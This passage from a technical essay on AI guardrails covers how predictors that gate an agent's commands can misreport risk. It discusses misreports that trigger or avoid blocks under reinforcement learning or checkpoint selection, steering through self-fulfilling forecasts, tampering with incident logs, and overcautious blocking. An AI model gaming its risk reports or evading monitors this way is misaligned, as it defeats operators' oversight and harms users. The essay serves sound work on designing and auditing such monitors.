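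A "disagreement-seeking" rule can strictly reward honesty even about actions that nobody takes. Under this rule, the decision maker always takes an action the predictors disagree about, if there is one. This deters lying, because any disagreement leads to a test. But if one predictor puts the risk of wiping a database at 97% and the other at 98%, the rule requires the operator to run the command. *Joint Scoring Rules* acknowledges that slight errors are enough to make the choice arbitrary.

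### A simpler division of labour

Oesterheld asked Hudson why two predictors should compete when they could divide the work. The first would recommend an action, and the decision maker would reward it in proportion to the resulting utility. The second would forecast that action's outcome and receive an ordinary proper score. Each would have a reason to be honest, even if they had different information, because the forecaster couldn't influence the recommendation.

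Hudson replied that this requires the decision maker to specify a utility function and then have a powerful system maximize it, which is the hard problem that predictors were supposed to avoid. With zero-sum scoring, a person reads the forecasts and chooses an action. Oesterheld answered that the decision maker would only have to judge the one outcome that occurred, whereas zero-sum scoring requires people to compare whole probability distributions. He argued that this is harder and gives predictors a reason to find actions whose forecasts merely look good. He granted that competition works for a wider range of preferences, including some that no expected utility can represent.

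Oesterheld's objection is strong for a gate. The outcome is usually just harm or no harm, and by choosing τ = 0.10 the operator has already specified how bad an accident is compared with a block, so a single predictor with the matching fixed score for blocks produces the right decisions. A second predictor is more useful when the operator can't put a value on the outcomes, or wants better estimates for commands just above the threshold.

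### Details that a forecast leaves out

An honest forecast can still mislead if it omits something that would have changed the decision. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager who can keep an old software system or deploy a new one.

| Outcome | Value to the manager | Chance if old system stays | Chance if new system goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
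| exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

The expected value is 7.6 for the old system and 7.45 for the new one, so the manager should keep the old one. A shorter forecast that merges the first two outcomes leads to the same decision. But suppose the new system had a 75% chance of exceeding the target and no chance of merely meeting it. Its expected value would be 7.75, so the manager should deploy it. The shorter forecast would be the same as before, so the manager would keep the old system, and no outcome would ever reveal the omission.

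Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can make a single predictor report the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant. When no detail matters, the score has to favour a report without any, but the predictor can then give that report every time. They therefore add a second predictor, which may split the first one's list of outcomes more finely. Both score higher when the list is short, but if the extra detail changes the decision, the second predictor's score rises and the first one's falls. The first therefore includes any detail that would change the decision. For a gate, such a detail might be that the "possible data loss" from a command includes the only backup.

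This reward depends on whether the decision changes, not on an outcome, so it works for actions that nobody takes. But it doesn't make the probabilities honest. The basic version assumes a full, honest forecast. When the predictors must also supply the probabilities, the mechanism adds zero-sum scoring, which has the same weak incentive for untaken actions. In one experiment, a model learned to reveal about 35 pixels of a handwritten digit on average, enough for a second model to classify the digit correctly more than 98.5% of the time. In six of eight cases in another experiment, training reduced the number of software tests that models proposed to a judge, mostly with little loss of accuracy. The experts in each experiment were copies of one model, so they always had the same information.

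### Forecasting a stand-in for harm

None of these methods tests a report on a command that never runs. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) replaces the missing outcome with a proxy, something related to the outcome that the decision maker can observe without taking the action. In the paper's example, a company is choosing between two product lines and has its own rough indication of how well one of them would do. Experts forecast this indication, and the company scores their forecasts against it with a proper scoring rule. The experts' payment doesn't depend on the decision, so the company can simply choose the product line that looks best.

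A gate's operator could use a reviewer who examines each command without seeing the predictor's report. As a worked example, suppose the reviewer flags two thirds of harmful commands and one third of harmless ones. A predictor that believes the risk is q should give the chance of a flag as

r = ⅔q + ⅓(1 − q) = (1 + q)/3

For a believed risk of 30%, r is about 0.43. The operator can recover the risk as q = 3r − 1 and compare it with τ. Honesty is strictly best at every level of risk, even though no dangerous command runs. However, the incentive is weaker. A misreport that shifts the recovered risk by d changes r by only d/3, so it lowers the expected Brier score by d²/9 instead of d².

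The proxy has to be verifiable and correlated with harm. It also has to be independent of the predictor's evidence among harmful commands and among harmless ones. If the reviewer and the predictor both treat any command containing the word "delete" as suspect, the predictor can forecast the reviewer's flags accurately without learning anything about harm. Wang and Pfeiffer also require that the person who supplies the proxy not collude with the forecasters. If the decision maker has no proxy, they suggest paying one expert a share of the profit to provide one. Alternatively, two experts can report their observations and earn a reward for agreeing, with a penalty if they agree just as often across unrelated tasks.

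The first version was tested in a simulation in which each expert's evidence was right two thirds of the time. After about five million rounds, a decision maker with three experts chose as well as a statistical model that had all the evidence. But the decision maker learned what the forecasts meant by taking actions at random and observing the results, and a proxy is supposed to make such trials unnecessary.

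A gate has the same difficulty, because the operator needs to know how often the reviewer flags harmful commands. Suppose the true rate is one half instead of two thirds. An honest forecast is then r = ⅓ + q/6, which the operator's formula turns into q/2. A command with an 18% risk appears to have a 9% risk, so the gate runs it. The operator can measure from the log how often the reviewer flagged harmful commands that ran, but the rate may be different for commands the gate blocked.

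## Training a guardrail to report harm honestly

The theorems about scores describe a predictor that knows how its report affects the gate and picks the report with the highest expected score. In practice, developers train a model, and training gradually changes its reports in response to a signal. Whether the model ends up like the predictor in the theorems depends on whether that signal reflects how the report affected the gate. Two training runs can use the same Brier score on the same commands but differ in whether their signals reflect this effect.

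### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a newspaper predicts that a bank will suffer a run, readers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Forecasts that change the outcome they predict are called performative predictions. The theory of scoring rules long excluded them. Boeken and colleagues quote a 1956 paper that lists among its assumptions that the forecaster can't influence the event.

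Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. They write f(p) for the probability the forecaster assigns to the event after publishing p. A forecast p is honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, meaning the forecaster still believes p after publishing it. There can be several honest forecasts. In their bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest because each causes the level of panic it predicts.

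In a simpler bank example, the chance of a run is 24% plus one fifth of the probability the newspaper publishes. The only honest forecast is 30%, because publishing it makes the real chance 24% + 6% = 30%. Its expected Brier score is −0.210. The forecast with the highest expected score is about 23.3%, which makes the real chance 28.7% and scores −0.207. Lowering the forecast slightly adds only a small penalty, because the penalty is the square of the error, and it makes a run less likely and so easier to predict. The forecaster gains 0.003 by publishing a number that is more than 5 percentage points too low.

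Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids this. For each score, there is some f whose only honest forecast doesn't score best. If f is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at 0 or 1. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the error is at most L × |p − ½|, where L is the most that the event's probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. In the bank example, the error equals this limit (0.2 × 0.267 = 0.053).

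With two outcomes and a known L, a score can be designed to keep the error as small as the operator likes. But to keep the error below 0.01 when L is 1, the paper's score has to make accuracy about 130,000 times as important near a probability of two thirds as near one half. Any other score that guarantees a small error has a similar imbalance, and with three or more outcomes no score can guarantee it. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear relationships between forecast and event, the best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and actual probabilities. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation of yes-or-no events, and built a simple class of scores that discourages it in a model with audits.

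A gate is a harder case than a bank because its response changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the operator asks "will this command cause harm?" about a command that would do harm 30% of the time if it ran. The gate runs the command if the predictor reports a probability below 0.10, which makes the true probability 0.30, and otherwise blocks it, which makes the true probability zero. No report matches the probability it leads to, so no honest answer exists. A predictor that optimizes its Brier score reports exactly 0.10, for a penalty of only 0.01. If the operator instead asks whether the command would cause harm *if it ran*, the honest answer is 0.30 whatever the gate does.

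### Which training methods learn to steer

Oesterheld and colleagues sort training methods by how they treat the outcome. In ordinary supervised learning, the model makes a report, and the update then moves the report towards the observed outcome as if that outcome were fixed. Programmers call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation leaves out the report's effect on the outcome. For a command that ran, the average slope of the Brier score is 2(q − p), where p is the report and q here is the true risk. The slope is zero when the two are equal, and it has no term for the gate. If the report influences the outcome weakly enough, such training settles on an honest fixed point when it starts near one.

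A developer can lose this property by accident. To train the predictor and gate as one system, the developer might replace the hard threshold with a smooth chance of running, r(p), that falls as the reported risk rises, and then differentiate the whole expression

r(p) × [−(p − q)² − q(1 − q)]

When the report is honest, the slope is −r′(q) × q(1 − q). This is positive because r falls as the report rises, so training pushes the report up and fewer commands are tested. Adding a fixed score of −0.09 for blocked commands changes the distortion, so that reports below 10% drift down and those between 10% and 90% drift up. Treating r(p) as a constant during the update removes both distortions.

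Reinforcement learning produces the same result without differentiating through the gate. The model samples various reports, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a command has a 5% risk and the model reports 0.05 half the time and 0.12 half the time. If a report of 0.12 triggers a block and blocks score zero, that report scores higher on average, so the algorithm shifts the model towards it. A method that learns the value of each possible report and picks the best one also favours 0.12 over 0.05.

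This is why leaving blocked commands out of a supervised loss is different from rewarding blocks, even though both assign a zero to a blocked command. In the supervised case, the zero is the size of the update, so a blocked command doesn't change the model. Reinforcement learning treats the zero as a reward, which is higher than the slightly negative reward expected for any report that gets tested. Leaving blocked commands out means that an honest but mistaken 40% estimate of harm for harmless deletions stays at 40%, but it doesn't train the model to favor blocking.

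Recording blocked commands as harmless is worse than leaving them out. While the gate blocks the command with a 30% risk, every record has h = 0 and the report falls. Once the report is below 0.10, the command runs, accidents push the report back up, and the cycle repeats. The report hovers around 0.10 and the command runs about a third of the time, because running it that often produces harm in about 10% of the records, which matches the report. The training method rewards honest reports, but these labels train the predictor to estimate whether harm occurs after the gate has acted, and that question has no honest answer for this command.

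Selection can bring steering back after training. Suppose a team trains two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) by supervised learning. It tries each in deployment on 100 configuration edits, each with a 2% risk of harm, and 100 deletions, each with a 6% risk. Checkpoint A reports both risks correctly. Checkpoint B differs only in reporting a 12% risk for deletions, so the gate blocks them.

| Checkpoint | Average score on commands it let run | Expected accidents | Average score if both face all 200 outcomes |
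|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.038 | 8 | −0.038 |
| B | −0.020 | 2 | −0.040 |

Either deployment measure leads the team to keep the checkpoint that overstates risk. Repeating this selection for every release amounts to a slow version of reinforcement learning. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly argue that an automated search that ranks training methods by their accumulated score favours those that steer, even if each method uses a stop-gradient. The remedy, shown in the last column, is to compare both checkpoints on the same recorded outcomes. This requires outcomes for deletions that B would have blocked.

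A language model may also misreport risk because of habits it learned in pretraining, before it was trained as a gate. Its pretraining text includes many security reviews whose writers exaggerated a risk to be safe or played one down to meet a deadline, and it may imitate them when asked for a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues warn more generally that a model trained with the right incentives can still pursue a different objective on new inputs. Supervised training on commands that ran can correct such a habit for predictions below the threshold, but the developer has to hope that the correction generalizes to predictions above it.

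### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI is an attempt to close all these routes at once. Bengio and colleagues set out its requirements in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the Scientist AI, plans to use it to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

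Training starts from a fixed dataset. Each record is either a fact, such as a measurement or a program's output, or a "communication act", which shows only that someone claimed something. If a security engineer says that branch deletions are dangerous, the dataset records the remark with its author and date. The predictor has to treat the danger itself as an unknown that may or may not explain the remark. This is meant to keep the predictor from imitating the engineer's habits.

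The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities obtained by updating a broad prior over causal theories on the dataset. The loss is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice of checkpoint favours a predictor because of what its deployed answers bring about. The team therefore can't compare checkpoints A and B by their accident records. The predictor can still be asked about consequences, and it can learn to forecast accidents as long as no one selects it for causing or preventing them.

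Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a question after future events are relabelled in a way that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, for instance by swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, within the range from one quarter to three quarters. Any forecast in that range fulfils itself, so an ordinary predictor could steer the marker to any position. The symmetry between left and right prevents an invariant predictor from steering towards +5 from both sides, but not from steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the property is hard to verify by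 observing a model's behaviour.

The predictor still has to account for the fact that publishing an answer can change the world. The design therefore treats a deployed report as an intervention, written do(report = q), and the predictor estimates the probability of an event given that someone sets the report to q. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, put the question roughly as: you may give some other answer, but what would the probability be if you gave this one? Surrounding code, called the scaffold, then searches for a q that equals the probability predicted when the report is set to q. If several values match, the scaffold selects one by written rules that people can audit. If none match, as with a badly worded question to a gate, it uses the q that comes closest to matching. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical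 questions is an open problem.

### A threshold on added risk

The Scientist AI's guardrail compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures risk in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold) ≥ α

where α is a limit the designers choose and a fall in risk counts as zero. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone asking whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, and the scaffold returns no prediction.

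The table applies the rule to commands, as a worked example with α = 2, and compares it with a plain threshold of 10%.

| Command | Risk if blocked | Risk if run | Excess log-odds | Plain threshold | Excess rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete a shared branch | 0.1% | 30% | 6.1 | blocks | blocks |
| restart a failing database | 50% | 20% | 0 | blocks | runs |
| update an unstable service | 10% | 20% | 0.8 | blocks | runs |
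| open a network port | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 4.6 | runs | blocks |

The excess rule handles the database case correctly because it has a baseline. But changes in log-odds depend on the factor by which the odds increase, so the rule blocks a port that adds one accident in 10,000 and allows an update that adds one in ten. That may suit catastrophes, where a hundredfold increase matters even from a tiny base. For everyday accidents, an operator would do better to use the difference in probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an action is the cautious choice, and say that settings where inaction is risky need a separate analysis.

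Small increases in the odds of harm can also add up. If each of 100 commands multiplies the odds by 1.05, each stays well within the limit on single answers, but together they may multiply the odds by about 130. The paper therefore sets a second limit, A_safe, on the total excess log-odds across a deployment. It leaves designers to show that the limit on single answers keeps the total below A_safe.

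### The bound on dangerous predictors

The central theorem concerns the predictors that training might produce on the way to its target. A predictor is "dangerous" if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than A_safe. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell and C_bad are defined by sorting all randomly initialized predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that fraction within any band. If at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training makes such predictors at most a thousand times as common, the chance of ending up with one is at most one in a billion. The proof only adds up the bands, so the strength of the bound depends on whether R_shell and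 C_bad are small.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 turns with each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This is meant only as an illustration, and the independence is doubtful because a network that has learned one false rule, such as that flattery is harmless, would make thousands of these errors together. C_bad is supposed to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that would steer it toward the dangerous predictors. Neither number can be computed in practice. Testers can refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none doesn't prove the claim.

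The theorem also defines harm relative to the posterior rather than the real world. If an honest posterior gives a deletion a 5% chance of causing harm and the true figure is 30%, the resulting accidents don't make the predictor dangerous in the theorem's sense. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents built on the predictor. They also say that a model might encode beliefs it can't express in words, so the design only partly solves the problem of extracting what a model has learned.

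An outside essay, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent, and that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly concedes this point, since its predictor does forecast the effects of its own answers. The broader worry remains because selecting hard for accuracy may favour a network that plans internally, and only C_bad, which has not been measured, protects the theorem's conclusion from that possibility.

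### What the next dataset contains

Consequence invariance applies to one training run on one dataset. Bengio and colleagues allow a new run to use a larger dataset that includes what happened after deployment, treated as ordinary records. When the predictor is a gate, those records cover only the commands that ran.

The second predictor can therefore correct an underestimate for permission edits, but an overestimate for harmless deletions carries over unchanged into the second round. Selective labels still cause these one-sided errors even when both training runs comply with every rule and give the predictors no incentive to lie.

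The paper's accuracy results don't cover this case. They require the data to become informative about everything observable, meaning everything that has some chance of being recorded and whatever can be deduced from it. The outcome of a command that the gate always blocks has no chance of being recorded, so the requirement can hold while the predictor learns nothing about blocked commands. The framework also treats the choice of which facts enter the dataset as exogenous (not caused by anything else in the model), but in the second round that choice depends on the first predictor's reports.

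The ban on selecting predictors by their consequences also needs to extend across runs. If a team abandons one design because its first predictor allowed too many accidents, and keeps another because its predictor allowed few, it has selected by consequences even though no single run contains a forbidden signal. A team can hardly ignore accidents, but it can respond by fixing the data or the threshold, and limit comparisons between designs to outcomes that don't depend on which design was gating actions.

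### Blocking on the worst plausible theory

When data about blocked commands are missing, an operator may want the gate to act on a more cautious estimate than its best one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers the case where one of several theories of the world is right, but we don't know which. Averaging the theories' forecasts can give the right one too little weight. Using the highest forecast of harm can't understate the risk, but it lets any theory block an action, however implausible the theory is. As a compromise, the paper proposes using only the theories that remain plausible given the data.

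They list the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays in the set if it holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and everything above it (this α is unrelated to the limit on log-odds). The bound is the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. A worked example has three theories about a kind of deletion:

| Theory | Probability | Risk it predicts | Share of the running total |
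|---|---|---|---|
| old branches are abandoned | 0.70 | 4% | 1.00 |
| a few are still in use | 0.25 | 8% | 0.26 |
| a hidden job depends on them | 0.05 | 60% | 0.05 |

The average prediction is 7.8%, so a gate with a 10% threshold would allow the command. With α = 0.10, the set contains the first two theories and the bound is 8%, so the command still runs. With α = 0.04, the set also includes the third theory and the bound rises to 60%, so the gate blocks the command.

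With probability 1 − δ, the bound is at least as high as the true risk at all times and for all actions at once, as long as α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. This guarantee holds even if the data aren't independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect its observations. If the observations are independent samples, the simpler rule of choosing the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm also works eventually. In the table, that is the third theory, whose product is 0.05 × 60% = 3.0%, compared with 2.8% for the first.

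The experiment used a bandit in which an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps per episode. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, giving 1,024 equally likely theories. If a reward exceeded a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. The researchers compared the two cautious rules with a guardrail that used the average prediction and a "cheating" guardrail that used the true theory, running 10,000 episodes for each setting.

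With α close to 1, the cautious guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the average prediction, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Even the cheating guardrail, which knew the risks perfectly, had a high death rate at a loose threshold of 0.1. This is unsurprising, since an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

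A second test covered actions with a true risk of 50%. For large α, the bound was usually too low on these actions, although it was high enough on most actions overall. The theoretical guarantee gives little protection at such settings. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and at α = 0.001 there is no guarantee at all. The experiment therefore shows that the bound can be made safe by making the guardrail nearly useless, but it doesn't show whether a middle setting works better than a plain average. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems.

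Blocking on a deliberately high bound can still be sensible when an accident would be very harmful, but the bound isn't an honest probability. The predictor in the table estimates 7.8%, not 60%. If it reported 60% on every such command, its reports would be badly calibrated and its Brier score would be 0.27 worse on average. A reviewer who sorted blocked commands by the bound would also rank a well-understood risk of 30% below a vague one with a bound of 60%. The system should store both numbers and let the gate use the bound. Blocking also keeps the bound high, because the probability of the hidden-job theory stays at 5% as long as no deletion runs.

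The paper also warns that one theory may predict harm while another predicts only *recorded* harm, and that the two fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A command that deletes the incident log would look safe under the second theory. The cautious set keeps both theories while they remain tied, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

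### Labels for actions that never ran

Neither honest training nor a cautious bound supplies outcomes for blocked commands, so the developer has to get labels from other sources, all of which use a substitute for the real outcome.

| Source | What the label measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| run on a disposable copy | visible damage to the copy | the copy lacks users, outside services and later events |
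| forecast by a world model | what that model already believes | it repeats the model's errors |
| human judgement | the reviewer's opinion | reviewers share habits and can't see hidden facts |
| judgement by another model | that model's opinion | it may share training data and blind spots with the predictor |

Running blocked commands on a copy of the server, or sandbox, comes closest to observing their real outcomes, because the predictor doesn't choose the result. Suppose these runs reveal three quarters of the harm that would occur on the real server, but miss delayed harm, such as a colleague needing a lost branch the following week. A kind of command with a 30% risk is then labeled harmful 22.5% of the time, and the gate still blocks it, but one with a 12% risk is labeled harmful only 9% of the time, and the gate lets it run. The developer can estimate how much harm the copy misses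 by replaying commands that have already run on the real server and comparing the results, though blocked commands may fail in ways the copy reproduces less accurately.

A world model's forecast adds no new evidence if it comes from the predictor itself. If the predictor believes the chance of harm is 40% and generates imaginary outcomes, 40% of them will be harmful, and training on them will teach it to answer 40% again. Bengio and colleagues use such imagined chains of cause and effect in the Scientist AI only to make its answers consistent with one another. That can still help, because a predictor that knows the branches are backed up nightly and how restoring a backup works may find that 40% contradicts its other beliefs. A separate model helps when it has evidence the predictor lacks, such as incident reports from other companies.

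Human and model judgements are easy to collect for any command, including those too dangerous to run even on a copy. The Scientist AI's treatment of text suggests recording each judgement as the fact that "the reviewer judged this command harmful" and treating "this command is harmful" as a hypothesis. Then, if a later sandbox run contradicts several reviewers, their other verdicts get less weight. If the dataset instead records h = 1, a reviewer's mistake is indistinguishable from an actual accident.

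### Error rates of agent guardrails

The meaning of a guardrail's error rate also depends on how cases are labelled. Claude Code's gate and ProbGuard both need labelled cases before their errors can be counted. A false alarm is a block on a harmless command, so counting false alarms requires deciding what each blocked command would have done. Misses are easier to count if the harm shows up in the log, but real accidents are rare, so evaluators tend to add invented ones.

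Suppose a guardrail misses 8 of 50 dangerous test commands and blocks 1% of harmless ones. With only 50 dangerous cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. If 100 of 10,000 commands in deployment are dangerous, then at these rates the guardrail blocks 84 of them and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks are false alarms even though it blocks only 1% of harmless commands. That 1% measures how often the guardrail blocks commands that a reviewer labeled harmless or, if the labels came from a sandbox, commands that left the sandbox copy intact.

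In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said the near-term use of the Scientist AI is to guard existing agents. The July 2026 paper specifies what the data pipeline must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, so the design can't yet be compared with working guardrails on either kind of error.

### A training procedure

The order of the steps matters because a mistake in an early step, such as recording a zero for a blocked command, carries through the rest.

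1. Write down the question. Ask for the chance of harm if the command runs, over a stated period, and separately for the chance if the gate blocks it and the agent does whatever it usually does next.
2. Freeze a dataset. For each command, record whether it ran, what decided that, how likely it was to run, and where any label came from. Leave the outcome of a blocked command blank.
3. Fill the blanks that matter most. Start with sandbox runs for kinds of command that the gate always blocks, then add judgements from people and models who haven't seen the predictor's report, stored as judgements.
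4. Train by supervised learning with a strictly proper score. Treat each outcome as given and let no gradient pass through the gate. If the project has to use reinforcement learning, pair it with a score that rewards honesty, such as weighted random runs, or at least the fixed score of −τ(1 − τ) for blocks.
5. Choose the checkpoint on held-out records that are the same for every candidate and include commands the candidates would block. Don't choose by accidents in deployment or by the average score on commands that ran.
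6. Keep the predictor's estimate and the cautious bound as separate outputs. Let the gate use the bound where a single accident would be ruinous and the estimate elsewhere.
7. Deploy the model without further updates. Run a small random share of blocked commands where the damage is limited and reversible, and record the chance each one had.
8. Build the next dataset from the old one plus the new records, and train again from step 4. Before adding the records, list the kinds of command that still have no outcome from any source, because retraining won't improve those estimates.

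## Checking the reports on blocked actions

Someone who has to judge a gate already in use will usually start with a calibration plot. It groups commands by reported risk and compares each report with the share of that group that did harm, so accurate reports lie on the diagonal. Behind a gate, the plot contains only the commands that ran. Suppose a month's log covers 1,000 commands and τ is 0.10:

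| Reported risk | Commands | Gate | Harmful if run | On the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | runs | 10 (2%) | yes |
| 0.06 | 300 | runs | 18 (6%) | yes |
| 0.16 | 100 | blocks | 8 (8%) | no |
| 0.40 | 100 | blocks | 20 (20%) | no |

Both points on the plot lie exactly on the diagonal, but every report on a blocked command is twice the true risk. For the commands reported at 0.40, the error doesn't affect the decision, since a 20% risk is also high enough to block. But the gate should have run the 100 commands reported at 0.16, because their true risk is 8%. A longer log wouldn't reveal this error, since it would only add evidence for the two points that were already right.

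The plot can also make accurate reports look wrong. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with outcomes recorded for only some patients. When the selection favoured patients without the outcome, the plot showed the model overpredicting risk. Human review after the predictor's report has the same effect. Suppose the predictor correctly reports an 8% risk of harm for each of 100 commands, and a reviewer then stops five of the eight harmful ones. Of the 95 that run, three do harm, or 3.2%, so the reported risk looks more than double what it should be. Precautions such as backups distort the plot in the same direction. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) warns that checking a valid model against outcomes under past decisions makes it look inaccurate in the cases where intervening helped.

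*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) defines the plot an auditor needs, which shows what the harm rate would be if every command in a group ran. An auditor can estimate this plot from random runs, using the same inverse-probability weights that Stripe gave to released charges. Such weights recovered the true curve in the clinical simulations. If the gate never runs a blocked command, the auditor needs another source of evidence.

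### Run a sample of the blocked commands

The most direct check is to run a random sample of blocked commands, either for real or on a sandbox copy, and compare the harm rate with the predictor's reports. This detects both overestimates and underestimates of harm, whatever caused them.

Near a risk of 0.3, the 95% confidence limits from n outcomes are about 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/n) on either side of the observed rate. To bring them within 0.05, the auditor needs

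n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7/0.05² ≈ 323

| Shift to detect around 0.3 | Outcomes needed | Blocked commands needed if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 36 | 3,600 |
| 0.05 | 323 | 32,300 |
| 0.02 | 2,017 | 201,700 |
| 0.01 | 8,068 | 806,800 |

These figures are minimums. With 323 outcomes, a true shift of exactly 0.05 falls outside the limits only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 660 outcomes.

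Detecting a shift one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many outcomes, and Lovén and colleagues prove that no test avoids this increase. They first analyze a simple test in which the auditor compares the observed rate with the midpoint between the reported risk and the suspected true risk. The chance of the observed rate falling on the wrong side of the midpoint shrinks exponentially with nΔ², where n is the number of outcomes and Δ is the size of the shift, so 2 ln(1/error)/Δ² outcomes are enough. For a shift of 0.05 and a 5% chance of either kind of mistake, that is about 2,400. This figure is cautious because it holds at every level of risk. They then show that every test needs on the order of 1/Δ² outcomes. The task is like telling a coin that lands heads 30% of the time from one that lands heads 25% of the time, and each toss provides information proportional to Δ².

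The exception is a report at the very end of the scale, such as a risk of zero, which a single accident refutes. If the true risk is 5%, 59 runs have a 95% chance of including an accident. The bound applies to the number of outcomes, not the number of reports, so a gate that runs a share ε of its blocked commands needs on the order of 1/(εΔ²) blocked commands.

Grouping the sample only by reported risk can hide large errors that cancel out. For example, the predictor might report 0.30 for every command when half have a 5% risk and half have a 55% risk. The auditor should also group by kind of command, and each kind then needs its own 323 outcomes. Rare disasters will probably not appear in the sample, and sandbox tests will miss any harm the sandbox can't reproduce.

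### Change the stated threshold

An auditor can also ask about the same command several times, in fresh conversations, changing only the threshold τ stated in the prompt. The chance that a command does harm if it runs doesn't depend on τ, so honest reports should vary no more than they would if τ stayed the same. Suppose the predictor believes a command has a 15% chance of doing harm. If it gains when commands are approved, it reports just under 0.10 when τ is 0.10 and an honest 0.15 when τ is 0.20. If it gains when commands are blocked, it reports an honest 0.15 when τ is 0.10 and 0.20 or more when τ is 0.20.

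This test doesn't require running any blocked commands, and the sample can be small. If the difference between two reports on the same command has a standard deviation of 0.10, about 16 commands are enough to estimate the average difference to within 0.05.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told language models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be between 0.1 and 100 times the reward for a right one, then asked them to answer or abstain and to report their confidence. Reported confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, but it was often badly wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-mini's average reported confidence was 0.91, with a calibration error of 0.84. So the test does not detect a predictor that gives the same wrong number every time, whether from a sincere mistake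 or a habit of exaggerating. It also does not detect one that ignores the stated threshold because it learned the real one in training.

When a predictor returns only a verdict, the auditor can check that a command blocked at a lenient threshold stays blocked at a stricter one. Moon applied the equivalent check to small open models that could answer a question or abstain. For up to 40% of the questions, no fixed belief could explain one model's decisions across thresholds. Passing the check doesn't show that a model follows the threshold, since a model that blocks everything also passes.

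A predictor's reports can change for reasons other than dishonesty, such as anchoring on a number in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after seeing a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight gave lower grades when they saw one. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. A warning to disregard the prior score did not reduce the effect in the one model and task where it was tested. In a closer analysis of a few cases, the presence of a prior score affected grades much more than its value did. An auditor should therefore compare reports under different stated thresholds, not with reports from a prompt that has none. As a control, the auditor can put the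 same numbers in the prompt under an unrelated label, such as a software version. If reports change just as much for version 0.20 as for a threshold of 0.20, the cause is probably anchoring.

A strict threshold can also suggest that the server holds valuable data, so an honest predictor might sensibly raise its estimate. Stating in the prompt that the threshold was drawn at random removes that reason for raising it.

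### Look for bunching around τ

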